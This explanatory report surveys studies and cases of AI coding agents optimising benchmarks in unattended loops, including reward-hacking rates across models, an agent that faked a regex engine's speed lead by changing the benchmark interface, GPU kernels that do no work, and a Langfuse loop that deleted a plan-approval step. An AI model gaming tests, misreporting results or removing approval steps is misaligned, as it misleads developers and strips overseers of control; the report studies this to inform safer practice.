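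Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, covering 90 datasets under two sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions already prohibited using the public test answers except through the scoring script. The second set added a validity rule, under which an improvement didn't count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources or any similar shortcut. The agent was to discard such a change and report the problem. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether the submitted program was reward hacking:

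| Model | All runs | Ordinary instructions | With the validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

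Kimi's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The rates under ordinary instructions also need careful interpretation. Using customers' past spending is good practice if the same customers will return, and those instructions didn't mention that the program would face new ones. Some standard methods, such as predicting from the most similar training rows, would also exploit the near-copies without the agent intending it. The judges counted such cases as reward hacking even if they came from ordinary optimisation. The 54% rate under the validity rule is harder to excuse because that rule mentions both duplicates and overlapping sources.

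Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with overlapping sources and 72.5% with near-copies, but in only 16.3% with coin flips. In the coin-flip runs, agents frequently read the forbidden test answers and used them to compare models, but the judges counted this towards the 16.3% only if it affected the submitted program.

In 59% of the 681 runs that both judges labelled as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in its own writing. It usually presented the shortcut as a successful method, but in 113 of the 681 runs (17%) it described the approach as invalid or questionable and submitted it anyway.

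### Telling an agent not to exploit shortcuts

The validity rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for most of the drop, and Sonnet 4.6's fell by 8.9. DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 points, though that could be chance. The rule had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. Among pairs of runs that took the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share in which the agent questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help.

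Prompt wording has made a much bigger difference elsewhere. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tests altered to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of simple programming problems. When a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to shape the code around them, its rate fell to 1%, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell only to 33%. On harder tasks in real software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

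Similar instructions can also have opposite effects on different models. Gabor and colleagues' earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, includes nine ambiguous problems whose tests are wrong or reject some correct answers. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight newer models on these problems, with 45 attempts each. A short instruction against reward hacking reduced the overall hacking rate from 23.6% to 16.9%. Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 11.1% to zero, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's doubled from 24.4% to 48.9%. A longer policy document that listed forbidden tricks reduced the overall rate to 9.7%. Gomez counts any edit to the test files as hacking, including some by agents that also submitted a correct solution.

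Specific prohibitions may work better than general ones. Before settling on their own tasks, the BAITBENCH researchers tried a benchmark in which an agent trains a small language model to do well on a test. None of four runs cheated under the original rules, which explicitly banned training on the test data and three other tricks, but four of five cheated without those rules. This is only suggestive because the runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, and a list of banned tricks can't include ones nobody has thought of.

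Other parts of the prompt also worked against the validity rule. The standing instructions told the agent that its goal was simply to get the best score and that it must never stop, whereas the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench allowed the agent to stop. This could explain part of the difference, although no experiment has compared the two prompts directly.

### Whether the rates measure a disposition

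In the recitation study, Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude a "generalizer" and Codex a "metric-maximizer", but only to describe the programs in their experiment. The study doesn't establish that Codex generally games its score and Claude doesn't. The same version of Codex memorised answers in all three runs of one set-up and in none of another. In *BAITBENCH*, a slightly older Claude Opus had the highest rate of gaming.

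Comparisons between benchmarks make a fixed disposition look even less likely. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games, for example a file containing the answer to a word puzzle or a bug that allowed illegal moves. Four models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Machine-learning tasks | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
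| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Hacking rates on the machine-learning tasks and in the games aren't directly comparable, because the shortcuts and counting methods differ. But the models' ranking also changes. Sonnet's rate is more than three times Kimi's on the machine-learning tasks, but half of Kimi's in the games. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a rate of 55% on the machine-learning tasks but never hacked in Gomez's 45 baseline attempts.

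The type of problem can matter more than the choice of agent. When Gabor and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5, it hardcoded answers in 0.7% of the 145 clear problems and in four of the nine ambiguous ones. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1% of the clear problems and three of the ambiguous ones. Roth and colleagues found that hacking generally increased as their games became harder, and that a model that hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again.

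Differences between models are more informative within one benchmark, since every model faces the same tasks. The harness could still explain them, because Claude usually runs in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. BAITBENCH reran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in a third harness, OpenCode, and found no significant change in either. So GPT-5.4's lower rate on those tasks probably comes from the model rather than from Codex. GPT-5.4 may still not be the safer choice for a different loop.

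The same researchers first ran Karpathy's original autoresearch project with Claude Code, Codex and three other agents, and saw no cheating. They then told agents that funding depended on the results, cut the computing budget and set impossible targets, and still saw no clear case. They attribute this to the project's detailed instructions and strict experimental routine. But they later built much the same routine into their own benchmark, and agents took the shortcut in most runs, so the reason may instead be that Karpathy's fixed evaluation offered fewer shortcuts.

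## Speed gains that hid costs

Making a program faster is an obvious job for an autoresearch loop. Running time is quick and easy to measure, it is a single number, and the loop can measure it as often as the budget allows. The loop can also check the new version's answers against the old version's, which are taken as correct, so nobody has to define what a better program would look like.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a function that adds up a shop's daily sales. It could keep every earlier total in memory, or build a large table when the program starts. It could store amounts in a less precise number format, which puts some totals off by a cent. It could drop the check for refunds with no amount, or assume that sales arrive in date order because they do in the benchmark. It could also replace ten readable lines with three hundred that handle each case separately. All of these changes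 can improve the timing, but a speed benchmark usually doesn't measure how they worsen memory use, startup time, precision, readability, or behaviour on unusual inputs and other workloads.

Some of these trade-offs are sensible. A slow start matters little for a server that starts once a month, but it is a problem for a command-line tool that starts a hundred times a day. The loop would accept the change in either program because the measured time is the same.

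### A regex engine that beat its benchmark

A regular expression, or regex, is a search pattern such as `colou?r`, which matches both "color" and "colour". In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes building a regex engine called FRE by running GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent in a loop for a month with hardly any supervision. He told it not to overfit to the benchmark but added no stronger safeguards, because he wanted to see what would happen.

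The benchmark was rebar, a fairly comprehensive collection of regex searches. The target was to beat the regex crate, a Rust library that Luu considers the fastest general-purpose regex engine. FRE roughly matched it on rebar after a couple of weeks. A couple of weeks later, the agent had FRE running 1.4 times as fast.

Luu then needed regex benchmarks that the agent had not optimised for. The first few he found were already part of rebar, and he didn't trust a model to design new ones. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a tool that searches files for text. On these, FRE was 10 times slower than the Rust crate, not counting the searches he gave up waiting for.

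The 1.4 is a geometric mean, which multiplies the speed ratios from all n benchmarks and takes the nth root. It gives every benchmark equal weight. An engine that was 100 times faster on one benchmark and 50 times slower on another would score √(100/50), or about 1.4, although few people would want to use it. Luu admits that a geometric mean is probably the wrong summary for rebar, which its own documentation calls "a biased barometer".

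He next told the agent that he was judging it against a held-out benchmark. FRE improved but was still 2.4 times slower than the Rust crate on the ripgrep benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks made little sense to include, and FRE was about 4 times slower on the ones that seemed to matter.

#### The benchmark result was wrong too

Until then, FRE had appeared to have a narrow lead on rebar. Before publishing, Luu spent about a minute checking how the agent had measured it. He had told the agent to run the benchmarks exactly as rebar does, but it had changed the interface in a way that allowed FRE some extra optimisations. With the proper interface, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust crate on rebar after a month of work on that suite, though still twice as fast as RE2, another established engine.

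Luu let the agent continue for a few hours, and it claimed a lead of 1.28 times. Another minute of checking turned up several more problems. For one pattern, FRE returned the number of matches without looking at the text. In another benchmark, it searched many lines at once when it was supposed to go line by line. Without these shortcuts, FRE was behind again:

| Point in the project | Speed against the Rust crate on rebar | Speed on ripgrep's benchmarks |
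|---|---|---|
| After a month | 1.4× faster (agent's figure) | 10× slower, some too slow to finish |
| After the agent learned of the held-out set | | 2.4× slower |
| With rebar's proper interface | 1.5× slower | |
| After a few more hours | 1.28× faster (agent's figure) | |
| Without the new shortcuts | 1.4× slower | |
| After another night | 1.5× faster (agent's figure) | |

Luu stopped there and did not check the last figure. Both of the leads he did check had disappeared.

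A few shortcuts like the match count can raise the average a lot, because a search that skips reading its text can look almost infinitely fast. In a suite of 100 benchmarks, one that appears 10,000 times faster raises the geometric mean by about 10%, and five such benchmarks raise it by 58%.

Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that other errors probably remain, so the exact ratios may be off. He also ran the comparison on an ARM server chip with vector instructions that FRE had special code for, which he concedes is arguably unfair.

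#### What Luu concluded

Luu's main conclusion is that an agent can easily win a substantial benchmark in a meaningless way, even when told not to. People have always gamed benchmarks, but gaming a large suite used to take expertise. Sun once found a trick that sped up one program in the SPECfp2000 suite 12-fold, and skilled engineers spent a lot of time looking for others like it. Faking FRE's result by hand would have required understanding string matching, processor vector instructions and compilers. Luu knows almost nothing about regex performance and only had to type for a few minutes. He now comes across a fake performance gain at least once a week.

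Luu's second conclusion is that telling the agent about the held-out set worked better than telling it not to overfit. The corrected rebar figure strengthens this conclusion, since an engine that is 1.5 times slower on familiar benchmarks and 2.4 times slower on unfamiliar ones isn't badly overfitted. But this was one project, and the agent also had more working time after the warning, which may account for some of the improvement. Luu doesn't know whether the trick generalises. The recitation study by Askarbekuly and colleagues also suggests that it helps to tell agents about the held-out set, though three other changes were made at the same time.

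He doesn't think another model can do the checking yet. When he has asked models to analyse performance claims, their answers have been related to what he would conclude but often quite wrong.

FRE tests what an agent does with almost no supervision. Aftandilian used agents to write another regex library, SafeRE, but broke down the tasks, reviewed the code and steered the agents throughout. Nobody has compared the two libraries, so they don't show how much the supervision affected speed.

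### Shopify's template engine

Liquid turns templates into web pages by filling in placeholders such as `{{ product.title }}`. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, created it in 2005, and hundreds of people have since contributed to it. In March 2026, Lütke used a coding agent called Pi to run a variant of autoresearch on it. *Shopify/liquid* (Willison, 2026) says that the agent ran around 120 experiments and that the resulting pull request contained 93 commits. The reported gains were 53% faster parsing and rendering and 61% fewer memory allocations. The 53% seems to be a cut in running time, which would make Liquid slightly more than twice as fast.

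This loop had a much better safeguard than FRE's. The script that timed each experiment also ran the project's 974 unit tests, which Willison considers essential to the effort. The tests came from years of human work on Liquid, so they covered many unusual cases that no agent would have thought of in two days.

The agent made many small improvements. It replaced a regex search for the next tag in a template with a search for a single byte, which was about 40% faster and cut parsing time by around 12%. It removed the need to reset a text scanner for each of the 878 tags. It also stored ready-made text for every whole number from 0 to 999, which avoided 267 allocations per render.

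These savings are real, but their size depends on the templates in the benchmark. A page that displays no small numbers, for example, gains nothing from the stored text. Hand-written byte scanning is also usually harder to read than the library calls it replaces, and neither the unit tests nor the timing measures readability. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* quotes Lütke as saying that the result was "probably somewhat overfit" but contained "absolutely amazing ideas".

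In April, jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, offered Shopify a new version of the tokenizer, the part of Liquid that splits a template into text and tags, and timed it against two others. The tokenizer in the released version 5.12.0 took 376 microseconds, Lütke's took 219 and jg-rp's took 196. Lütke's change therefore made this stage much faster on another person's computer, but the loop had not found a further 11% reduction in time.

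Those timings used YJIT, a compiler that speeds up Ruby programs while they run. With YJIT off, neither Lütke's tokenizer nor the one in 5.12.0 beat the much older method from version 5.6.0, whereas jg-rp's did. The released version already had this weakness, so the loop didn't cause it. But anyone running Liquid without YJIT would have gained less from the change than the headline suggests.

It is unclear whether Shopify ever merged the pull request. In April, jg-rp was still treating it as separate from the release. It might not have mattered much to Shopify's own shops. When Shopify set out to replace its storefront software that summer, the part that executed Liquid templates was already in Rust, not Ruby (Shopify, 2026). Speeding up the open-source Ruby version would therefore mainly have helped its other users.

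### Kernels that were fast only on their own

FRE and Liquid are single projects, but in an earlier study appended to the SpecBench paper, Zhao and colleagues ran thousands of optimisation attempts and counted how often a faster benchmark result meant a faster program.

In the main experiment, the agent had to speed up GPU kernels in 43 tasks from KernelBench. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as normalising a list of numbers inside a neural network. The loop timed each kernel in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and measured how quickly the model trained. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the kernel got faster on its own but training did not, or if the training test failed.

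The study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs of 100 steps per task. It found that 73.8% of the kernel optimisations improved the isolated timing without improving training. That figure includes runs in which the agent also criticised its own work. The rate for the plain loop alone was 78.5%.

One reason is simple arithmetic. If a kernel accounts for a fraction p of the training time and becomes s times faster, the speedup for the whole job is

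1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a kernel takes 5% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 2.6% faster. Making it 1.1 times faster speeds up training by less than 0.5%, which can be hidden by the variation between runs. Some of the 73.8% may therefore be real improvements that were too small to matter.

Other kernels did less than the job required. Zhao and colleagues mention edits that switched off gradients, which a model needs to learn. Such a kernel runs faster in isolation but is useless for training. Agents also wrote code for a narrow range of input sizes, or lowered numerical precision for the entire program. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many cases were of each kind, so "reward hacking" here covers both broken kernels and disappointing ones.

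The problem grew as the search continued. The gap between the share of tasks that succeeded in training and the share that succeeded on the isolated timing rose from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains, after which the loop increasingly selects changes that help only the benchmark. This fits Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, where the proxy score kept rising after the real gains had stopped. A developer who stops at step 10 loses some speed on the benchmark but perhaps little elsewhere.

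The second experiment used ten ALE-Bench problems, which require programs that find good solutions to scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. The agent optimised its score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers judged the result on the full hidden set. In 46.8% of optimisations, only the visible score improved. The kernels may have done worse because a kernel has to work as part of something much larger, whereas an ALE-Bench program does the same job on more cases in the full test.

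The ranking of the models also changed between them:

| Model | Kernel tasks, plain loop | ALE-Bench, plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Claude had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on ALE-Bench, while GPT-5.1-Codex had the reverse. The ALE-Bench rates are imprecise because they come from only ten problems, but the models' ranking also changed between the machine-learning tasks and the text games. GPT-5.1-Codex also had the largest average difference between apparent and real kernel gains, so its false gains tended to be larger.

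### Optimisations that do nothing

An agent can also present old code as a new optimisation. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels to replace standard operations in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. They found the model using six tricks. It sometimes called the standard operation itself, or called it and passed the result through a new kernel that only copied it. It wrote kernels that added zero or multiplied by one. It also ran a new kernel and ignored the result, put the kernel in a branch of the program that never ran, or wrote one and never called it.

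A correctness test can't catch most of these tricks, because the standard operation still does the computation and the output is right. The tricks don't make anything faster either. They were still rewarded in training because a correct kernel got about half the maximum reward for just matching the speed of PyTorch's own compiler, TorchInductor.

FRE's shortcuts, by contrast, skipped work that the benchmark was meant to time or changed the test conditions. The kernel with gradients switched off is similar, since it does less work than the old one. The mildest kind of shortcut is code that works properly but only for the inputs in the benchmark.

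Tehrani and colleagues used two checks. The first traces the names used in a program from its starting point and rejects the program if none of them is a new kernel. This catches a kernel that is never called, but misses one in a branch that never runs, because its name still appears in the code. For the second check, GPT-5 reviewed each program against a list of known tricks, with an extra category for new ones. They also removed benchmark problems that a program could solve by filling in a constant or doing nothing.

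With these checks in place, their full search agent produced correct kernels for up to 97.4% of 264 problems. It beat TorchInductor on 72.9% of them, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.12 times. This is good evidence that agents can genuinely make kernels faster. Without the search, the fine-tuned model averaged only 0.81 times TorchInductor's speed, so most of the gain came from searching. But the timings are again for isolated problems, and the same kernels could speed up a full training run by much less.

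### Gains that held up

Max Woolf, a data scientist, has spent months asking agents to rewrite slow algorithms in Rust. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (2026), he reports speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the domain, accumulated over several generations of models since Claude Opus 4.5.

Woolf's first project was UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data with hundreds of columns to a few dimensions. When he told Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was "as fast as it can be", it adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped. He then wrote a stricter prompt that required the agent to time the unchanged code first, then make every processor benchmark at least 1.2 times faster than that baseline. He prohibited it from tampering with the benchmarks or using `unsafe` code, which bypasses some of Rust's protections against memory errors. The agent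 met the target and continued working.

These rules deal with several of the problems in FRE. Because every benchmark had to improve, a huge gain on one couldn't make up for a loss on another, as it can in a geometric mean. Woolf also asked for benchmarks of different sizes, up to 100,000 rows by 768 columns, since a method that suits small datasets may be slow on large ones. Because the baseline is fixed, many tiny false gains can't add up to a large one. The benchmarking tool, criterion, estimates whether each difference is more than noise. A text search is enough to check whether the agent used `unsafe`.

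The agent wrote the benchmarks itself, which is the kind of work Luu found models do badly, so a mistake in them could still inflate a result. Noise or a lucky choice of input size seems unlikely to produce a 20-fold gain under these rules, but a 2-fold speedup is worth checking more closely.

#### Tuning to a known workload

Overfitting is less of a worry when the developer knows exactly what the program must do. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu returned to FRE and applied it to his own ripgrep searches, many of which Codex had run on his laptop over about a month. Half of the patterns were at least 55 characters long, often lists of function names, and the slowest 1% of searches took almost a minute or more, which a person would not have guessed.

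FRE could translate a search pattern into machine code, which made long searches fast, but the translation took time. Luu had an agent modify ripgrep so that it started searching normally, prepared the machine code in the background, and switched to it once it was ready. A few very simple searches became 2 to 4 times faster, but the gain was about 7% on representative held-out searches of the kind that should benefit. In a separate experiment, an agent tuned FRE's ordinary engine to one set of Luu's searches, and the tuned engine ran 2% faster than standard ripgrep on a later set.

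Those gains are tiny compared with the ones claimed for rebar, but they are much better evidence because they come from real searches that the agent had not tuned for. Luu accepts that the background translation slows short searches by taking a processor thread from them. The tuned engine could also lose its advantage if his searches change. Even so, a few minutes of typing got him optimisations that would once have taken an expert days, and he expects large companies to start tuning software to individual customers' workloads.

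He still thinks setting up the experiment needs human judgement. While building a program to play the board game Azul, he twice let a model choose how to spread work across processors, and its reasoning was wrong. He spent half an hour reading about the subject and had the code rewritten. He also set up a sound way to tell whether a change made the program play better. The agents could then optimise the program like anything else, and it became the strongest Azul program in the world by a wide margin.

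#### Shopify's storefronts

The most heavily used software among these examples is the program that displays Shopify's online shops. A small group of engineers used many agents to rewrite it from Ruby into Rust in about 90 days. Shopify reports that the new version uses half the processor capacity, has half the median response time, and loads pages for several of the company's largest merchants up to three times faster. These figures come from live traffic of tens of billions of requests a day, not from a separate benchmark.

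To protect correctness, Shopify's engineers saved examples of how the old software behaved and had the agents match them. The agents also kept looking for behaviour that the examples didn't yet cover. The old program was a far more complete specification than any purpose-written list of tests would have been. Most projects to speed up software have an existing program to compare against, which is a large advantage over building something new. However, the rewrite changed an average of 1.4 million lines a week, and response times don't measure how hard that code will be to maintain.

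### A loop that deleted its approval step

Langfuse makes software for managing the prompts in AI applications, and it learned more from a badly chosen target than from the score its loop achieved. It wanted to improve a skill, a set of written instructions that tells a coding agent how to move prompts out of a customer's code and into Langfuse. Speed was only part of this target:

score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × efficiency

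In each experiment, the loop changed the instructions and had an agent follow them in six small test projects. Automatic checks on the resulting code measured correctness. Completeness was the share of prompts the agent moved, and efficiency was higher when the agent took fewer turns. After 14 experiments, the score had risen from 0.35 to 0.824.

The biggest improvement came from removing a safeguard. The original instructions required the agent to present its plan and wait for approval before changing any code. No user was present during the tests, so the agent never got past planning. The loop removed this step and added an instruction not to ask for confirmation. Correctness on the first three projects rose from 0 to 1 in one experiment. If the overall score is a plain average of the six projects, that alone added 0.25, more than half of the total rise. The change is harmful for customers,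 since most people would want to see the plan first.

The efficiency term also led the loop to remove an instruction to fetch Langfuse's current documentation before writing code. This saved turns, but the agent would then follow outdated instructions whenever Langfuse changed its software. Langfuse concluded that anything not measured gets cut. The loop also deleted whole sections on reusing shared text and on linking prompts to records of their use, because none of the six test projects needed them.

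Other changes were useful. Langfuse marks variables with double braces, but the agent kept writing single ones, so the loop moved a warning about this from a table to a more prominent place. It also had the agent list every prompt before editing anything. On a project with 12 prompts in nine files, results had been erratic but stayed above 0.88 after this change.

Langfuse's staff found all of this by reading the changes one by one. The final score was little help in telling good changes from harmful ones, because both had raised it. The staff kept the good changes, discarded the rest, and said they would use the method again. They recommend treating the loop's output like a junior engineer's proposal.

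### The cases side by side

A blank cell means that nobody has shown a cost.

| Project | What the loop measured | What improved | What it cost | How the cost came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRE | Speed on rebar | Apparent lead of 1.4× over the Rust crate | 10× slower on other searches, later 2.4×; the lead itself was false | Luu ran held-out benchmarks and checked how the agent had measured the speed |
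| Liquid | Parsing and rendering time, with 974 unit tests | 53% faster, 61% fewer allocations | Probably some overfitting | Lütke's own judgement |
| GPU kernels | Speed of each kernel alone | Isolated speed | No training gain in 73.8% of optimisations, some kernels unusable | Zhao and colleagues measured full training runs |
| ALE-Bench programs | Score on a limited set of cases | Visible score | No gain on the full set in 46.8% of optimisations | Zhao and colleagues ran the full hidden set |
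| Makora's kernel agent | Correct output and speed, with checks for fake kernels | 2.12× TorchInductor's speed | | |
| Woolf's Rust libraries | Every benchmark against a fixed baseline | 2× to 20× faster | | |
| ripgrep with machine code | Time for Luu's own searches | About 7% on suitable held-out searches | Slower short searches | Luu expected it from the design |
| Shopify's storefront software | Match with the old software's behaviour | Half the processor use and median response time | | |
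| Langfuse's skill | Correctness, completeness and number of turns | Score from 0.35 to 0.824 | Lost the approval step, documentation check and two features | Staff read every change |

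## Maintainability and security that the tests do not measure

A slow search shows up as soon as somebody runs the right benchmark, as Luu did with FRE. Maintainability and security are harder to check. Code can become difficult to change without behaving any differently, so the problem stays hidden until somebody needs to change it. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users never send the input that triggers it. Most tests use ordinary inputs with known answers, so they reveal little about either quality.

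### One function after four repairs

Here is an invented example. A website records when each user logged in, and a short Python function checks whether a login is more than an hour old:

```
def is_expired(login):
    return time.time() - login.created_at > 3600
```

A loop watches the site's error reports. Whenever this function crashes, the loop has an agent fix the crash and add a test that reproduces it. The first crash happens because there is no login record at all, so the agent treats a missing record as expired. The second involves a record with no creation time, and the agent substitutes the current time. In the third, the creation time is text instead of a number, so the agent converts it. In the fourth, the text can't be converted, and the agent catches the error and reports the login as still valid. The function now looks like this:

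```
def is_expired(login):
    if login is None:                 # turn 1
        return True
    created = login.created_at
    if created is None:               # turn 2
        created = time.time()
    if isinstance(created, str):      # turn 3
        try:                          # turn 4
            created = float(created)
        except ValueError:            # turn 4
            return False
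    return time.time() - created > 3600
```

Every test passes and the crashes have stopped, but a login with a missing or unreadable creation time now never expires, because it looks brand new each time the function checks it. The agent's tests miss this because they check only that the function no longer crashes.

If all the faulty records came from one import script, a better repair would have been to correct the script and make the database refuse any login without a numeric creation time. The last three additions would then have been unnecessary. The loop never directed the agent to this repair, because each turn gave it one crash in one function.

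In *The Coming Loop* (June 2026), Armin Ronacher writes that current models respond to a local failure with a local defence, and that they "add fallbacks instead of making bad states impossible." They tend to handle an error even when the surrounding code rules it out. A loop amplifies this tendency because each iteration can add another small defence, making the system harder to understand while it appears more robust.

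Ronacher sees little improvement in newer models. He thinks hands-off runs of Claude Code with Fable produce worse code than he was getting the previous autumn, partly because the agent now works alone for half an hour or more, when a person would previously have steered it. This is one programmer's judgement, and he has high standards for code he cares about.

He also thinks loops work astonishingly well for some jobs, including performance experiments, security scanning and porting programs between languages. He used agents himself to port MiniJinja, a template engine, to Go. These jobs mostly produce findings, throwaway code or mechanical translations of existing code, whereas his complaint is about new code that has to last.

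### Extending the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. The first version, from March, had 20 problems and covered 11 models. The figures below come from the expanded May version, which had 36 problems and covered 15 models, unless stated otherwise.

Each problem has three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps across all problems. The agent writes a small program from scratch, then receives a series of new requirements and extends its own code to meet them. In one problem, the first step is a tool that searches Python files for exact text or regex matches. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout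 the first version has to undo that work later.

The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses its internal structure. Every step starts in a fresh session with only the project's files, much as in a Ralph loop, and the agent never sees the tests.

#### Two measures of quality

The first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, an old measure that is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Orlanski and colleagues give every function a "mass":

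mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The original `is_expired` has two lines, a complexity of 1 and a mass of about 1.4. After four repairs it has twelve lines, a complexity of 5 and a mass of about 17. Its mass has grown twelvefold, but it still counts as a simple function because its complexity is below the threshold.

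The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a variable the program uses only once. The March version had 137 of these patterns.

#### What happened over the steps

No agent solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier steps, on 14.8% of steps. It passed the core tests, which cover only behaviour the specification mentions or shows, on 66.8% of steps.

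Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the worst function from 27.5 to 69. Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

One function by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. In the first step of a problem called forge, `main()` used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth step, the agent had replaced that with a handwritten loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, without ever moving the repeated code into a shared function. The complexity of `main()` rose at every step, from 13 to 92, and its length went from 38 lines to 240. By the formula above, its mass grew about 18-fold.

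OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, but Anthropic's did not:

| Model | Steps passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

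The remaining eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.6, and most had an erosion between 0.66 and 0.76. The Claude figures fit Ronacher's impression, though the changes between Opus versions are small compared with the variation between problems. The GPT figures suggest that the habit isn't a permanent feature of language models. Both companies have since released stronger models, and these results don't show whether those are better or worse in this respect.

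#### Compared with code that people wrote

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same two measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, using 13,667 commits. The current versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. A project's popularity made little difference.

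The agents' code also seemed to get worse faster. Verbosity rose by 0.0144 per step, against 0.0022 for the human projects, and erosion by 0.0264 against 0.0053. These rates are much less reliable than the averages because the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step is a complete new feature. For the human projects, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from the whole history, so a step could be one small edit or a year of work.

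Human code wasn't stable either. Of the human projects with enough commits to compare, 68% ended up more verbose than they started, not far below the agents' 75.5%. The gap was wider for erosion, which rose in 53% of the human projects and 77% of the agents' runs.

People did not write their own versions of the 36 benchmark programs, so human and agent code cannot be compared directly on the same task. The human projects are also ones that somebody kept maintaining, and badly tangled projects may be more likely to be abandoned. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing small new programs with established projects, although a twofold difference in both measures is large.

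#### Whether erosion makes the next change harder

The benchmark provides hardly any evidence that tangled code is harder for agents to extend, although this is the reason given for caring about erosion. A program's erosion at one step had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next step and 0.167 with that step's cost. Program length correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502.

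In the March version, a step cost 2.9 times as much at the end of a problem as at the beginning. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since the agent has more code to read, but duplicated code adds to the length. The evidence therefore only half supports the idea that messy code stops mattering once agents do all the maintenance. Within eight steps, the messiness itself didn't stop the agents, but the amount of code made them more expensive to run.

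Eight steps is also few compared with the hundreds of changes an unattended loop may make. The study did not measure how long a person would take to understand the resulting code.

#### Asking for better code

Three GPT models also ran the benchmark with a prompt called "anti-slop". It told the agent to keep the code clean, avoid giant functions, and minimise unusual defensive checks, deep nesting and variables used only once. The effect on quality was large:

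| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Orlanski and colleagues emphasise that the code usually still got worse from step to step, with GPT-5.4 the one exception. Their warning is fair for long loops, where a steady decline eventually outweighs a good start. But they give the improvement too little credit. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was lower than that of the human projects, and its verbosity was close to theirs.

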